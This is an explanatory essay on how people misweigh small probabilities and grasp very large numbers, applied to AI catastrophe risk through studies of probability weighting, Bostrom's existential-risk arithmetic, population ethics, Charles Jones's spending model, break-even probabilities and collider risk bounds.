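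Most people have used AI many times without a catastrophe, which resembles a run of harmless draws. Judging by that experience alone, they would probably give a rare disaster too little weight. The comparison is imperfect, because the students sampled the same gamble they later played, whereas experience with today's chatbots may be a poor guide to much more powerful systems. People who know about the danger mainly from percentages in news articles are more like the students who read the odds, and may give it too much weight.

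### Strong feelings and unfamiliar numbers

*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) found that the weight people give a small probability depends on how much emotion the outcome arouses. The weighting function leaves this out, so it gives a 1% chance of losing money the same weight as a 1% chance of something terrifying. People in the study preferred a less emotional prize to a more emotional one when the prize was certain, but chose the more emotional prize when they had only a small chance of winning.

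No single weighting function can produce that reversal. If people value $50 more than a kiss, multiplying both values by the same weight leaves the money ahead. The weight must therefore depend on the outcome. Rottenstreich and Hsee propose that the weighting curve bends more sharply for emotional outcomes, so the step from impossible to barely possible has a large effect and further increases in probability have much less. Someone afraid of an electric shock may be nearly as worried by a small chance of one as by a large chance.

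The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the extreme case probability neglect, in which people react to how bad an outcome is and ignore how likely it is. Parents may keep their children home at Halloween over extremely rare reports of razor blades in sweets. Travellers afraid of plane crashes may drive instead, which can be more dangerous. Sunstein argues that this leads people to overreact to frightening risks and demand costly protection against very unlikely harms.

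A person who vividly imagines AI killing everyone may be just as alarmed by a 1 in 10,000 chance as by a 1 in 100 chance, because strong emotion distracts them from the probability. But Yudkowsky observed that people often discuss the end of humanity calmly, and someone who feels little about an outcome doesn't have that distraction.

Even calm people find it hard to tell small probabilities apart. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people the likelihood of a serious accident at a chemical plant and examined whether they could judge how safe different plants were. People needed fairly rich context to do this, in particular comparisons with other hazards whose positions on the probability scale they could see. Respondents in the bird survey had the same difficulty when given a single number.

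This supports writing the probability down, provided that familiar risks appear beside it. A chance of 1 in 10,000 means more to a reader who also learns which everyday dangers are ten times more likely and which ten times less. Comparing AI catastrophe with fatal car accidents can help readers judge its likelihood, but those accidents usually kill a few people at a time, and a reader reassured by a familiar probability may forget how many more an AI catastrophe could kill.

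### Whether weighting is a taste or a mistake

Economists have often treated probability weighting as a preference. In this view, people overpay for insurance because they dislike small chances of a large loss more than expected value allows. A newer explanation is that gambles are hard to value, so people take shortcuts. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) cites Enke and Graeber (2023), who argue that people are unsure of their own calculations and fall back on a default answer. If the default is somewhere in the middle, relying on it makes small probabilities seem larger and large ones smaller.

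Oprea tested the idea by removing the risk. Participants saw 100 boxes, of which, for example, 10 contained $25 and 90 were empty. In the lottery version, a computer would open one box at random and pay out its contents. In the "mirror" version, the participant would receive the average of all the boxes, which is $2.50 for certain. The mirror involves no chance, so valuing it at anything other than $2.50 is a mistake, whatever a person's attitude to risk.

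People made much the same errors with the mirrors as with the lotteries. They overvalued the mirror with 10 full boxes and undervalued the one with 90, and overall this pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. People who showed it strongly in one version tended to show it strongly in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. It was stronger among those who answered quickly or inconsistently. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is mistakes people make when something is complicated to value. However, the lowest probability in the experiment was 10%, so the results may not extend to risks of 1% or less.

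Critics think the participants were confused. An analysis on the research blog Data Colada points out that 75% of them made errors on comprehension questions about the task. The typical participant among the other 25% valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, came from about 21% of all participants, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

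Data Colada also explains how confusion could look like probability weighting. A 10% chance of $25 has an expected value of $2.50, near the bottom of the range of possible answers. Someone who answers at random will usually name a higher figure, and so will appear to overweight the 10%. With a 90% chance, a random answer will usually be too low. Oprea has replied that participants who made no errors still show the pattern in their average valuations of mirrors, and that using medians hides it.

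*Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (Wakker, 2025) objects that Kahneman and Tversky never claimed probability weighting was rational, and that they derived it from general features of perception that also operate where there is no risk. Wakker argues that complexity helps explain why people weight probabilities as they do, and that finding the same pattern in Oprea's riskless mirrors supports prospect theory. The dispute is partly about words, because Oprea uses "preferences" only for choices that reflect people's real interests, while economists commonly use it for whatever people choose.

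### Calculation as a remedy

How much authority a calculation should have depends on why people give small risks extra weight. If they truly dislike small chances of disaster, a formula that gives a 1% risk 1% of the weight leaves out something they care about, and a democratic government might have reason to respect that preference. If they are taking a mental shortcut, the formula may be closer to what they would choose after careful thought. Oprea argues that the extra weight comes from such shortcuts and that policy should not accommodate the resulting mistakes.

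But the same research gives little reason to expect that seeing a calculation will change people's minds. When Oprea made the arithmetic easier, by using 4 boxes instead of 100 and sometimes $20 instead of $25, the results hardly changed. Oprea also cites earlier studies in which showing people a gamble's expected value made little difference to what they thought it was worth. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the computer displayed each gamble's expected value, and the students still weighted the probabilities unevenly.

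Explicit arithmetic can remove this distortion only if the decision follows from the result. An official who reads that the expected loss is $10 trillion, then decides by feel how much that matters, may bring the distortion back. The formula also needs a probability, which for AI catastrophe is a guess. If people drift towards the middle of the probability scale when they are unsure, that guess could be too high.

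### Which way intuition errs

People can support opposite views of how the public judges AI catastrophe by choosing different findings from this research. Those who think the public underrates the risk can point to the insurance bids of zero and to the students who sampled a gamble without encountering its rare loss. Those who think the public is too frightened can cite the weighting function, the effect of ambiguous odds and Sunstein's work on fearsome risks.

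Misweighing a small probability makes a large difference when the stakes are high. As in the earlier example, removing a 1% chance of a quadrillion-dollar catastrophe is worth $10 trillion. Someone who gave the risk a weight of 4% would act as though removing it were worth $40 trillion, and someone who rounded it to zero would pay nothing. The research does not establish which error is more common when the subject is AI.

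A person's response to the same gamble also varies. When students in Tversky and Kahneman's study valued the same gambles more than once, the correlation between their answers across sessions averaged only 0.55. Oprea found that changing how people were asked for a valuation altered their answers about four times as much as removing the risk altogether. A person's reaction to a 1% chance of AI catastrophe could similarly depend on whether they read the figure in a table, heard a frightening story or thought about their own uneventful use of a chatbot.

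These experiments are therefore good reason to distrust intuition about a 1% risk from AI, but they do not show that intuition underestimates it.

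## Why very large numbers are hard to grasp

Scope neglect can affect people who understand the number involved. Innumeracy means misunderstanding the number itself, for example by thinking a million is about half of a billion. Multiplication can keep feelings out of a calculation, but people still have to understand the inputs and the answer.

### Number numbness

In a 1982 column for *Scientific American*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called the difficulty of grasping very large numbers "number numbness". Hofstadter told a joke that the philosopher Michael Huemer repeats in a slightly different form in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008). In Huemer's version, an astronomer says that the sun will burn out in five billion years, and a man in the audience panics. When the astronomer repeats the figure, the man relaxes, because he thought he had heard five million.

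Hofstadter also used the word "innumeracy", which the mathematician John Allen Paulos popularized in a 1988 book of that name. Paulos recommended tying large numbers to something familiar, such as time. A million seconds is about eleven and a half days, and a billion seconds is almost 32 years.

Converting a number into seconds works well for death tolls, since the world's population is only about eight billion. It is less useful for the numbers some writers attach to the far future, such as 10^52. The universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old, so 10^52 seconds is more than 10^34 times its age, which nobody can picture either.

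### Placing a million on a line

In 2013 the psychologist David Landy and his colleagues Noah Silbert and Aleah Goldin published two experiments in which American adults marked the positions of large numbers on a line. On a line from a thousand to a billion, a million belongs almost at the left-hand end. According to Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers*, about half the participants did fairly well, but about 35% put a million near the middle and spread other numbers evenly within each half, as if "thousand", "million" and "billion" were evenly spaced.

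Psychophysical numbing might suggest a different pattern, in which people sense quantities on a logarithmic scale. A million falls in the middle under both patterns, but other numbers fall in different places. The table shows where four numbers would fall on a one-metre line under each pattern.

| Number | Correct position | If number words are equal steps | If the scale is logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
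| 500 thousand | 0.05 cm | 25 cm | 45 cm |
| 1 million | 0.1 cm | 50 cm | 50 cm |
| 10 million | 1 cm | 50.5 cm | 67 cm |
| 500 million | 50 cm | 75 cm | 95 cm |

The mistaken participants could tell 10 million from 500 million, but they treated the number words as if they were equal steps apart. This looks more like a misunderstanding of language than a general loss of sensitivity to quantity.

The researchers also asked participants to evaluate imaginary geopolitical scenarios. Those who treated the number words as equal steps tended to be more optimistic about strategies that would achieve very little. If a billion people are in danger, a plan that would rescue a million of them helps one person in a thousand, but someone who thinks of a million as halfway to a billion might believe it solves much of the problem. The samples were small, and the correlation doesn't show that the mistake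 caused the optimism.

The same mistake could distort comparisons between disasters. A person who makes it might see eight million deaths as about halfway between eight thousand and eight billion, and so greatly underestimate how much larger a disaster that killed everyone would be.

Number lines are an imperfect test of what people understand, however. In *Knowledge on the line*, Chesney and Matthews (2013) got adults to give logarithmic-looking answers for ranges they normally handle well by writing the numbers in unfamiliar ways. A badly placed mark may therefore mean only that the notation confused someone. Explicit arithmetic could confuse people in the same way, because many readers seldom see numbers written like 10^52.

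### What being good with numbers changes

Numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, affects choices even when the numbers are small. In a 2006 study, Ellen Peters and colleagues offered people a prize for drawing a coloured jellybean from one of two bowls. One bowl held 10 beans, 1 of them coloured, which gave a 10% chance of winning. The other held 100 beans, 9 of them coloured, which gave a 9% chance. People who scored low on a numeracy test were more likely to choose the bowl of 100, apparently because nine winning beans looked better than one.

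Highly numerate people did worse on another of the study's tasks. Some participants rated a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 and otherwise no gain or loss. Others rated the same bet with a 5-cent loss in place of the zero. The expected values are

(7/36) × $9 = $1.75 and (7/36) × $9 − (29/36) × $0.05 ≈ $1.71.

The bet with the loss is slightly worse, but highly numerate participants who saw only that bet rated it more attractive than a similar group rated the other bet. Peters and colleagues explain that $9 looks good beside a loss of 5 cents, and that numerate people are more likely to make the comparison. Skill with numbers can therefore cause errors as well as prevent them, particularly when someone sees only one of the options.

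### Growth and repeated risks

People also underestimate quantities that grow by multiplication. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the first few values of a pollution index that was growing exponentially and asked them to predict a later one. Most guesses were far too low.

Huemer gives a more extreme illustration. Imagine folding a very large sheet of paper, a thousandth of an inch thick, in half 50 times. Each fold doubles the thickness, so the result is

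2^50 × 0.001 inches ≈ 1.1 trillion inches ≈ 18 million miles.

Huemer thinks most people would guess less than a hundred feet, though he doesn't cite an experiment. After seven folds the paper is only about an eighth of an inch thick, so the first folds give little idea of how thick it will get.

Small risks that people take many times can mislead them in a similar way. Huemer cites a 1978 study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in which people were more willing to wear seat belts after learning the lifetime risk of injury instead of the risk per trip. Suppose the chance of an injury is 1 in 100,000 on each trip and a person makes 40,000 trips. The chance of at least one injury is

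1 − (1 − 0.00001)^40,000 ≈ 33%.

A 0.1% chance each year that AI causes a catastrophe is equivalent to a 9.5% chance over a century, if the annual risk stays constant. The first figure sounds negligible and the second alarming, so even analysts who write the probability down may get very different reactions depending on which figure they use.

### Checking Bostrom's multiplication

Professionals make mistakes with large numbers too. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates the value of slightly reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. He estimates that an advanced civilisation could support 10^54 years of human life, lived by computer emulations of human brains, or 10^52 lives of about 100 years each.

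Bostrom then gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, and imagines reducing existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point". The calculation goes like this:

1. A 1% chance of 10^52 lives is 10^52 × 10^−2 = 10^50 expected lives.
2. A billionth is 10^−9 and a percentage point is 10^−2, so the reduction in risk is 10^−9 × 10^−9 × 10^−2 = 10^−20.
3. Multiplying the two gives 10^50 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives.
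4. Dividing by a billion, or 10^9, gives 10^21.

The reduction in risk is therefore worth 10^21 times as much as a billion lives. Bostrom's paper gives the figure as "a hundred billion times as much", which is only 10^11. A critic on an online forum noticed that this is too small by a factor of ten billion. A surveyor who was wrong by the same factor could measure a gap of one metre as 26 times the distance to the moon.

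The error is easy to miss because the printed and correct figures are both enormous, and both support Bostrom's conclusion that even a minute reduction in existential risk is extremely valuable. But the difference matters when someone questions an input. Suppose a sceptic thinks the expected number of future lives is 10^15 times smaller than Bostrom assumes. The reduction in risk would still be worth a million times as much as a billion lives using the correct figure, but only 100,000 lives using the printed one.

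A related confusion appears in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), a Slate Star Codex blog post about AI risk that mentions saving "10^54 people". Bostrom's 10^54 is in years of life, so treating it as a number of people overstates the stakes by a factor of a hundred.

The post is mainly about very small numbers. In it, Scott Alexander responds to a critic who suggested that the chance of preventing an existential catastrophe might be 10^−17 or 10^−66, and that nobody knows which. Alexander replies that "nothing is ever 10^-66" and that people should never use such a number. The two probabilities look similar on the page, but the first is 10^49 times the second. If a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, an event with probability 10^−17 is a little less likely than winning twice in a row, and one with probability 10^−66 is less likely than winning eight times in a row.

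Multiplying the larger probability by 10^54 gives 10^37, while multiplying the smaller one by the same number gives a trillionth. Changing a few characters in an exponent can therefore make a project seem either overwhelmingly important or worthless. A person who can't tell these exponents apart can't sensibly choose between them, though whether such enormous stakes should settle a decision is a separate question.

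Bostrom's mistake also shows an advantage of explicit arithmetic. He wrote down each input, so a reader could repeat the calculation and find the error. If he had written only that reducing existential risk was incomparably important, readers would have had no calculation to check.

### Whether to trust intuitions about huge populations

Philosophers face a version of this problem in population ethics, which asks how the number of people and the quality of their lives affect how good the world is. The best-known puzzle is Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", which holds that for any population of very happy people, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Most philosophers who consider this find it hard to believe.

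John Broome argues in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that people's intuitive reactions to very large numbers are poor evidence. Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, quotes his remark that "these numbers are beyond intuition", even for the best philosophers thinking about tens of billions of people. Broome compares moral intuition to the skill of early bridge builders, who could judge a log by eye, whereas engineers needed a theory once they began to span wide rivers with steel and concrete.

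Huemer agrees, and gives two reasons why intuition might go wrong. When people imagine two populations, their feelings depend strongly on how happy the average person is and only weakly on how many people there are. They also underestimate how a small value adds up when it occurs many times, as they do with the folded paper. The first reason is closer to scope neglect than to innumeracy, since Huemer accepts that people know a billion years of pleasure is a thousand times as long as a million years, even though their feelings don't reflect it.

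Huemer instead reasons from principles that do not require anyone to imagine a crowd. He describes three possible worlds, using a scale of well-being on which any life above zero is worth living.

| World | People | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at level 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | the same 1 million at level 101, and 99 million more at level 1 | 200 million |
| Z | the same 100 million people, all at level 3 | 300 million |

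A+ seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the added people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because the same people have more total well-being and share it equally. If both claims are true, then Z is better than A, even though nobody in Z is more than slightly happy. Opponents usually reject the first step and deny that adding people with barely worthwhile lives is harmless.

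Pummer defends intuition with an example about pain. Many people believe that two years of excruciating torture for one person is worse than any number of mild, minute-long hangnail pains, each felt by a different person. A sceptic like Broome or Huemer would reply that nobody can imagine billions of years of hangnail pains, so intuitions about the comparison are unreliable.

Pummer grants that people can't imagine such numbers, and asks what they would think if they could. He starts with amounts they can imagine. Two years of torture seems worse than 4 years of hangnail pains, and also worse than 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 years of them. If some much larger amount would seem worse than the torture, Pummer argues, people should become a little less confident that the torture is worse as the number of years rises. He and many others don't become less confident, so he infers that they would still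 consider the torture worse if they could imagine billions of years of hangnail pains.

Intuitions about durations we can imagine are a weak guide to much longer ones. Pummer considers a rival argument that starts with the claim that 10,000 hangnail pains are worse than one second of torture. At that rate, two years of torture, or about 63 million seconds, would correspond to 630 billion hangnail pains, which would last about 1.2 million years at a minute each. A person who accepted the rate might still feel no doubt that the torture was worse than 128 years of hangnail pain, because 128 years is only about a ten-thousandth of that total. Someone who judged a repeatedly folded sheet of paper by its first seven folds would be just as confident that it would stay thin, but it would become very thick with enough further folds.

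Pummer answers that people stop accepting the rate long before the numbers become unimaginable. Once the torture lasts minutes or hours, many doubt that any number of hangnail pains would be worse. He also points out that a total can keep growing without ever passing some limit, and the badness of mild pains might have such a limit even though the thickness of the paper does not. His argument gives people who share his intuitions some reason to keep them, but it works only if they can notice a very slight loss of confidence.

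*Our intuitive grasp of the repugnant conclusion* (Gustafsson, 2022) offers another explanation of why intuition fails. According to *The Repugnant Conclusion and intuitions about large number cases* (Jacobsson, 2019), Gustafsson attributes the difficulty to extreme trade-offs rather than to large numbers as such. This helps with a problem for Broome, which is that versions of the repugnant conclusion can involve fairly small populations. For instance, adding up well-being makes 1,001 lives at level 1 better than a single life at level 1,000. A person can easily picture a thousand people, so reluctance to accept that result can't come from an inability to imagine billions. It could still come from the difficulty of weighing a very large benefit for one person against very small benefits for many.

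In a student thesis, Jacobsson objects that people's judgements about these cases are systematic. If an extreme trade-off only made people unsure, some should err in one direction and some in the other. A defender of Gustafsson's view therefore has to explain why so many people reject the larger population, which Jacobsson thinks is difficult for at least one version of the repugnant conclusion.

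In *Against Large Number Scepticism*, Mogensen (2022) also finds the case against these intuitions unconvincing. He considers the survey evidence of scope neglect and diminishing sensitivity to lives lost, which might seem to support Broome and Huemer. That evidence concerns how much people will pay or how strongly they react, so a sceptic still has to show that the same weakness explains a considered judgement about which of two populations is better.

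### What the dispute means for extinction

People can make many of the judgements they need to make about an AI catastrophe without settling this dispute. Eight billion deaths are worse than eight million if nothing else differs, and Pummer notes that even the sceptics accept such comparisons. They follow from the principle that more of a bad thing is worse, so nobody has to imagine the numbers to make them.

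The dispute matters when people weigh the deaths against the loss of future generations. Most participants in the experiment by Schubert and colleagues did not regard extinction as uniquely bad. If Broome and Huemer are right, that reaction is weak evidence about the value of trillions of possible future lives, and the opposite feeling, that 10^52 possible lives must outweigh every present concern, is equally untrustworthy.

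Pummer's method would begin with futures that people can imagine. They could consider how bad extinction would be if it prevented one further generation, then two, then four. If each addition made the loss seem substantially worse, they would have some intuitive support for giving great weight to the long-term future. If the additions soon stopped mattering to them, they would have some support for the opposite view, although a sceptic could blame their reaction on scope neglect. On Gustafsson's account, judgements would be least reliable about extreme trade-offs, such as Bostrom's minute reduction in risk for an astronomical number of lives. A 1% risk to everyone now alive involves a less extreme trade-off.

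Relying on theory, as Broome recommends, does not give a single answer either. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, explain that the "total view", which adds up everyone's well-being, makes preventing extinction a major priority because so many good lives could follow. Several rival theories also support that priority if future lives are good enough. But some "person-affecting" theories deny that creating happy people makes the world better. An analyst who accepts one of these would not count the loss of Bostrom's 10^52 future lives as making extinction worse.

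## A calculation of AI catastrophe, step by step

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asks what people alive today should pay to lower the chance that AI kills them all. The main calculation leaves out future generations.

### From a percentage to a yearly payment

Jones uses a risk of 1% over the next two decades as a benchmark, which is lower than the typical answer in a survey of AI researchers. To most readers, 1% and 0.1% are both just small numbers. Multiplying them by the world's population makes the difference clearer:

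0.1% × 8 billion = 8 million expected deaths

1% × 8 billion = 80 million expected deaths.

Eight million is a little less than the population of Switzerland, and 80 million is a little less than that of Germany. These are averages over the possible outcomes, not predictions, since in this scenario either everyone dies or nobody does. The multiplication shows a tenfold difference between two risks that can seem about equally serious.

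Jones then works out what the risk means for one person. At the usual $10 million for a statistical life, a figure that has its critics, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000.

Average income in the United States is about $86,000 a year. This step replaces a direct judgement of how much avoiding a 1% risk is worth. In insurance experiments, some people pay nothing to avoid such a risk and others pay far too much.

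The $100,000 is more than a year's income, so nobody could pay it every year, but it covers the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. Spread over 20 years, it is $5,000 a year, or just under 6% of income, and over ten years it is $10,000 a year, or nearly 12%. For 340 million Americans, $5,000 each is $1.7 trillion a year. These sums assume that the money removes the entire risk. If it removed only half, the most worth paying over 20 years would be $2,500 a year per person.

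Yearly and total amounts are easy to mix up here. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner (2006) gives the example of a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, an average of 2,500 deaths a year. He points out that the yearly cost of protection has to be compared with the yearly expected loss, not the total.

### The comparison with Covid

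Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic to argue that six per cent of income is not an absurd amount to spend on a danger that might not exist. The pandemic killed 1.3 million people in the United States. The mortality rate was about 0.3%, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their economic activity. If Americans gave up that much over a 0.3% risk, they might reasonably give up at least as much over a 1% risk. An amount proportional to the risk would be about 13% of GDP.

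Jones puts little weight on this analogy, because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. Using an early mortality estimate of 0.44%, Jones and two colleagues calculated in 2020 that avoiding the pandemic altogether would have been worth 28% of GDP.

There are two further problems. The 0.3% died despite the precautions, so that figure doesn't measure how much risk the lost 4% of GDP removed. And the 4% reflects how people behaved when they were frightened and could see the death toll rising. It shows that a rich country can bear a cost of that size, but using it to judge what safety is worth brings back the kind of reaction that the arithmetic was supposed to replace.

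### What the spending achieves

People who rate a public problem as important tend to offer more money for it, whether or not the money would achieve much. Jones's full model deals with this by including the effect of the spending. The risk that remains is

(1 − f) × r + f × r × (1 − e)^Y.

Here r is the risk if nobody spends anything, and f is the share of that risk that money could ever remove. Y is total spending, measured in years of GDP, and e is the share of the removable risk that disappears when a country spends one year's GDP.

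In the baseline case, r is 1% and both f and e are one half. Half of the risk is therefore permanent, and the rest shrinks as spending grows:

0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^Y.

Spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second would cut it only to 0.625%. Jones assumes the danger arrives after ten years and calculates the share of GDP that the country should spend in each of those years. The table gives the published results for the baseline and for several changes to a single input.

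| Inputs | Best share of GDP to spend each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

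These percentages are much too high for the inputs. Jones allows for the fact that people will be ten years older when the danger arrives, discounts the future slightly, and values the rest of a typical life at about 120 years of income. Removing all of the removable risk is then worth

0.5% × 120 = 0.6 years of income.

But spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income and removes only two thirds of the removable risk. People would pay more than two and a half times what complete protection is worth and get only partial protection.

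The cause is a mismatch between yearly and total amounts, much like the one Posner warned about. Jones's equation includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. When the cost includes all ten years, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is nothing. Spending initially lowers the risk at a rate of 0.35 percentage points for each year's worth of GDP, and 0.35% × 120 is 0.42 years of income. The first dollar therefore buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and later dollars buy less.

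The earlier figure of $5,000 a year doesn't have this problem, because it divides a total by the number of years. The correction also doesn't show that money spent on AI safety is wasted. Nobody has measured how much spending a year's GDP, more than $30 trillion, would reduce the risk, so the calculation relies on a guess, and the answer is sensitive to it. If spending that much removed 90% of the removable risk instead of half, the first dollar would buy about $1.38 worth of safety.

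The curve also leaves out the possibility that spending makes things worse. A reader of the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked what Jones had assumed about risk reduction per dollar, and was very concerned about what $100 billion a year would do. They had noticed that many people who try to make AI safer accuse one another of increasing the danger.

### Ten million simulations

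To avoid relying on one set of guesses, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different inputs. Each run drew a risk between 0% and 2%, a removable share of that risk between 0% and 100%, a value of life between $5 million and $15 million, and a period of 5 to 20 years before the danger arrives. The effectiveness of spending a year's GDP ranged from 0% to 99%. All values within each range were equally likely.

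The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of runs and zero in about 33%, mainly those where the risk was very low or money could do little to reduce it. When Jones raised the highest possible risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8%.

The simulations use ranges of inputs instead of a single best guess, which people can forget was a guess. They also show which inputs matter. But Jones chose the ranges, and drawing from them 10 million times adds no information about AI. Spending at least 1% was best in 65% of runs, though this does not mean there is a 65% chance that such spending is justified.

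The runs also use the equation that contains the mismatch. If the cost included every year of spending, the best amount to spend would be zero in most runs. Gilson nevertheless reported the published average in January 2026, along with Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

### The break-even probability

There is a simpler way to test the $310 billion, which needs no curve and no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Spending is worthwhile if

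reduction in probability × value at stake > cost.

Dividing both sides by the value at stake gives the break-even probability, the smallest reduction in risk at which the expense is worth its cost:

break-even probability = cost ÷ value at stake.

If the value at stake is the lives of 340 million Americans at $10 million each, it comes to $3.4 quadrillion. The break-even probability is then

$310 billion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion ≈ 0.00009, or about 1 in 11,000 a year.

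The threshold for the $100 billion a year that Jones called straightforward to justify in an August 2025 talk is about 1 in 34,000. Counting all eight billion people at the same value would lower the threshold for the $310 billion to about 1 in 260,000.

Nobody can answer well how likely an AI catastrophe is, so the calculation replaces that question with the narrower one of whether a programme would reduce the chance by more than 1 in 11,000 a year. Two people who put the risk at 2% and 20% might agree on the answer. The narrower question is still hard. A chance of 1 in 11,000 looks so small that a reader may assume any large programme would reduce the risk by more than that.

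Spending $310 billion a year for ten years would have to cut a 1% risk to about 0.91% to be worth the cost. In Jones's baseline, it would cut the risk only to about 0.97%, so the programme would not be worth it. The actual effect could be much larger or smaller, and supporters of the programme have to explain why they expect it to remove about a tenth of the risk.

Posner used a version of this calculation in the 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), a review of the book, explains Posner's "inverse cost-benefit analysis". Posner divided what governments already spend on a danger by the loss it would cause if it happened. The result is the probability at which that spending would equal the expected loss.

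One of the examples was an asteroid about two kilometres across. Posner estimated that it would kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3 quadrillion at $2 million a life. Governments were spending about $4 million a year on the problem, which would equal the expected yearly loss if the chance of a strike were roughly 1 in 800 million a year ($4 million ÷ $3 quadrillion). The estimated chance was about 1 in 250,000 a year, some 3,000 times higher, so Posner concluded that governments should spend more.

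An estimate of the risk is needed only after the division, to compare with the result, and if the two differ by a factor of 3,000, even a very rough estimate will do. The method is much less useful when the gap is small or there is no estimate. Reason magazine, reporting on one of Posner's talks, guessed that US spending on bioterrorism implied a yearly probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 of an attack that killed 100 million Americans. It added that it was hard to argue that the spending was too low, because Posner had not estimated how probable such an attack was.

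Parson's main objection is that Posner compares the implied probability with the whole risk and ignores how far spending would reduce it. If no available measure can make a disaster less likely, nothing should be spent on preventing it, however terrible it would be. The right amount to spend may also be far less than the expected loss if a cheap measure would remove the danger completely. The break-even calculation for AI avoids this objection because it is based on the reduction in risk, but somebody then has to judge how large that reduction would be.

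Parson also found an error in one of Posner's calculations, as a reader did in one of Bostrom's. For abrupt climate change, Posner's figures imply a probability of about 1 in 39,000, but his book gives 1 in 388,000.

A break-even probability for AI also considers only one danger, leaving out pandemics, nuclear war and everything else that the same money could help prevent. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily prevent them all, even if preventing each one on its own would be worth the cost. If ten separate dangers each seemed to justify giving up 6% of income, paying for all ten would take 60%, and the later payments would hurt far more than the first.

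### The "safe" odds of destroying the Earth

Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in 2000, physicists examined whether its collisions might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. They thought this was impossible in theory. As an extra check, they used the survival of the Moon and the stars, which cosmic rays have bombarded for billions of years, to calculate upper bounds on the risk.

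A team at CERN, the European physics laboratory, put the risk below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". That does sound safe, and is about the same as a typical American's annual chance of being killed by a shark.

The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the bound by the six billion people then alive:

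0.00000002 × 6 billion = 120 expected deaths.

Kent argued that the government would never have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. The Brookhaven team's most cautious bound, 1 in 100,000, gave 60,000 expected deaths. In an earlier draft, the team had said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000, which gives 600,000 expected deaths, left "a comfortable margin of error". The team removed the reassuring descriptions after Kent criticised them.

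Here the arithmetic replaces the habit of rounding a tiny probability down to zero. That habit does little harm when one swimmer is at risk, but the collider would have put everyone at risk. The CERN team had also written that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. Over that time, a bound of 2 in 100 million per decade is consistent with the Earth probably being destroyed.

Kent distinguished a bound from an estimate. The CERN figure means that the risk is at most 2 in 100 million, and it may well be zero. The 120 deaths are therefore a way to judge whether the bound is reassuring without support from theory, not a forecast. Kent's test is to ask whether people would go ahead if they knew the risk was exactly as high as the bound allows.

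He also compared the bounds with British rules on nuclear waste, which limit some risks of killing a handful of people to 1 in a million a year. If each death counts equally, the limit for an experiment that could kill everyone would be around 10^−15 a year. The leader of the CERN panel rejected this approach and called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

The panel leader is wrong to object to the multiplication, but there is some reason to be wary of how people use the result. Posner treated a figure between the two teams' bounds, 1 in 10 million a year, as the actual probability. According to Parson, this produced an expected loss of $500 million, enough to turn the collider's estimated net benefit of $400 million into a net loss of $100 million. With the CERN bound, the expected loss falls to $10 million and the collider still has a net benefit. Both results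 depend on treating the highest risk that the evidence allows as the most likely.

### What a six-week delay achieves

Calculation can also show that a measure achieves less than it seems to. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next AI model. The company wanted time to improve security and to make the model behave more reliably as people intend. Readers may assume that a six-week delay postpones any danger by about six weeks.

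The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay to one large training run. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic has not stopped its other research.

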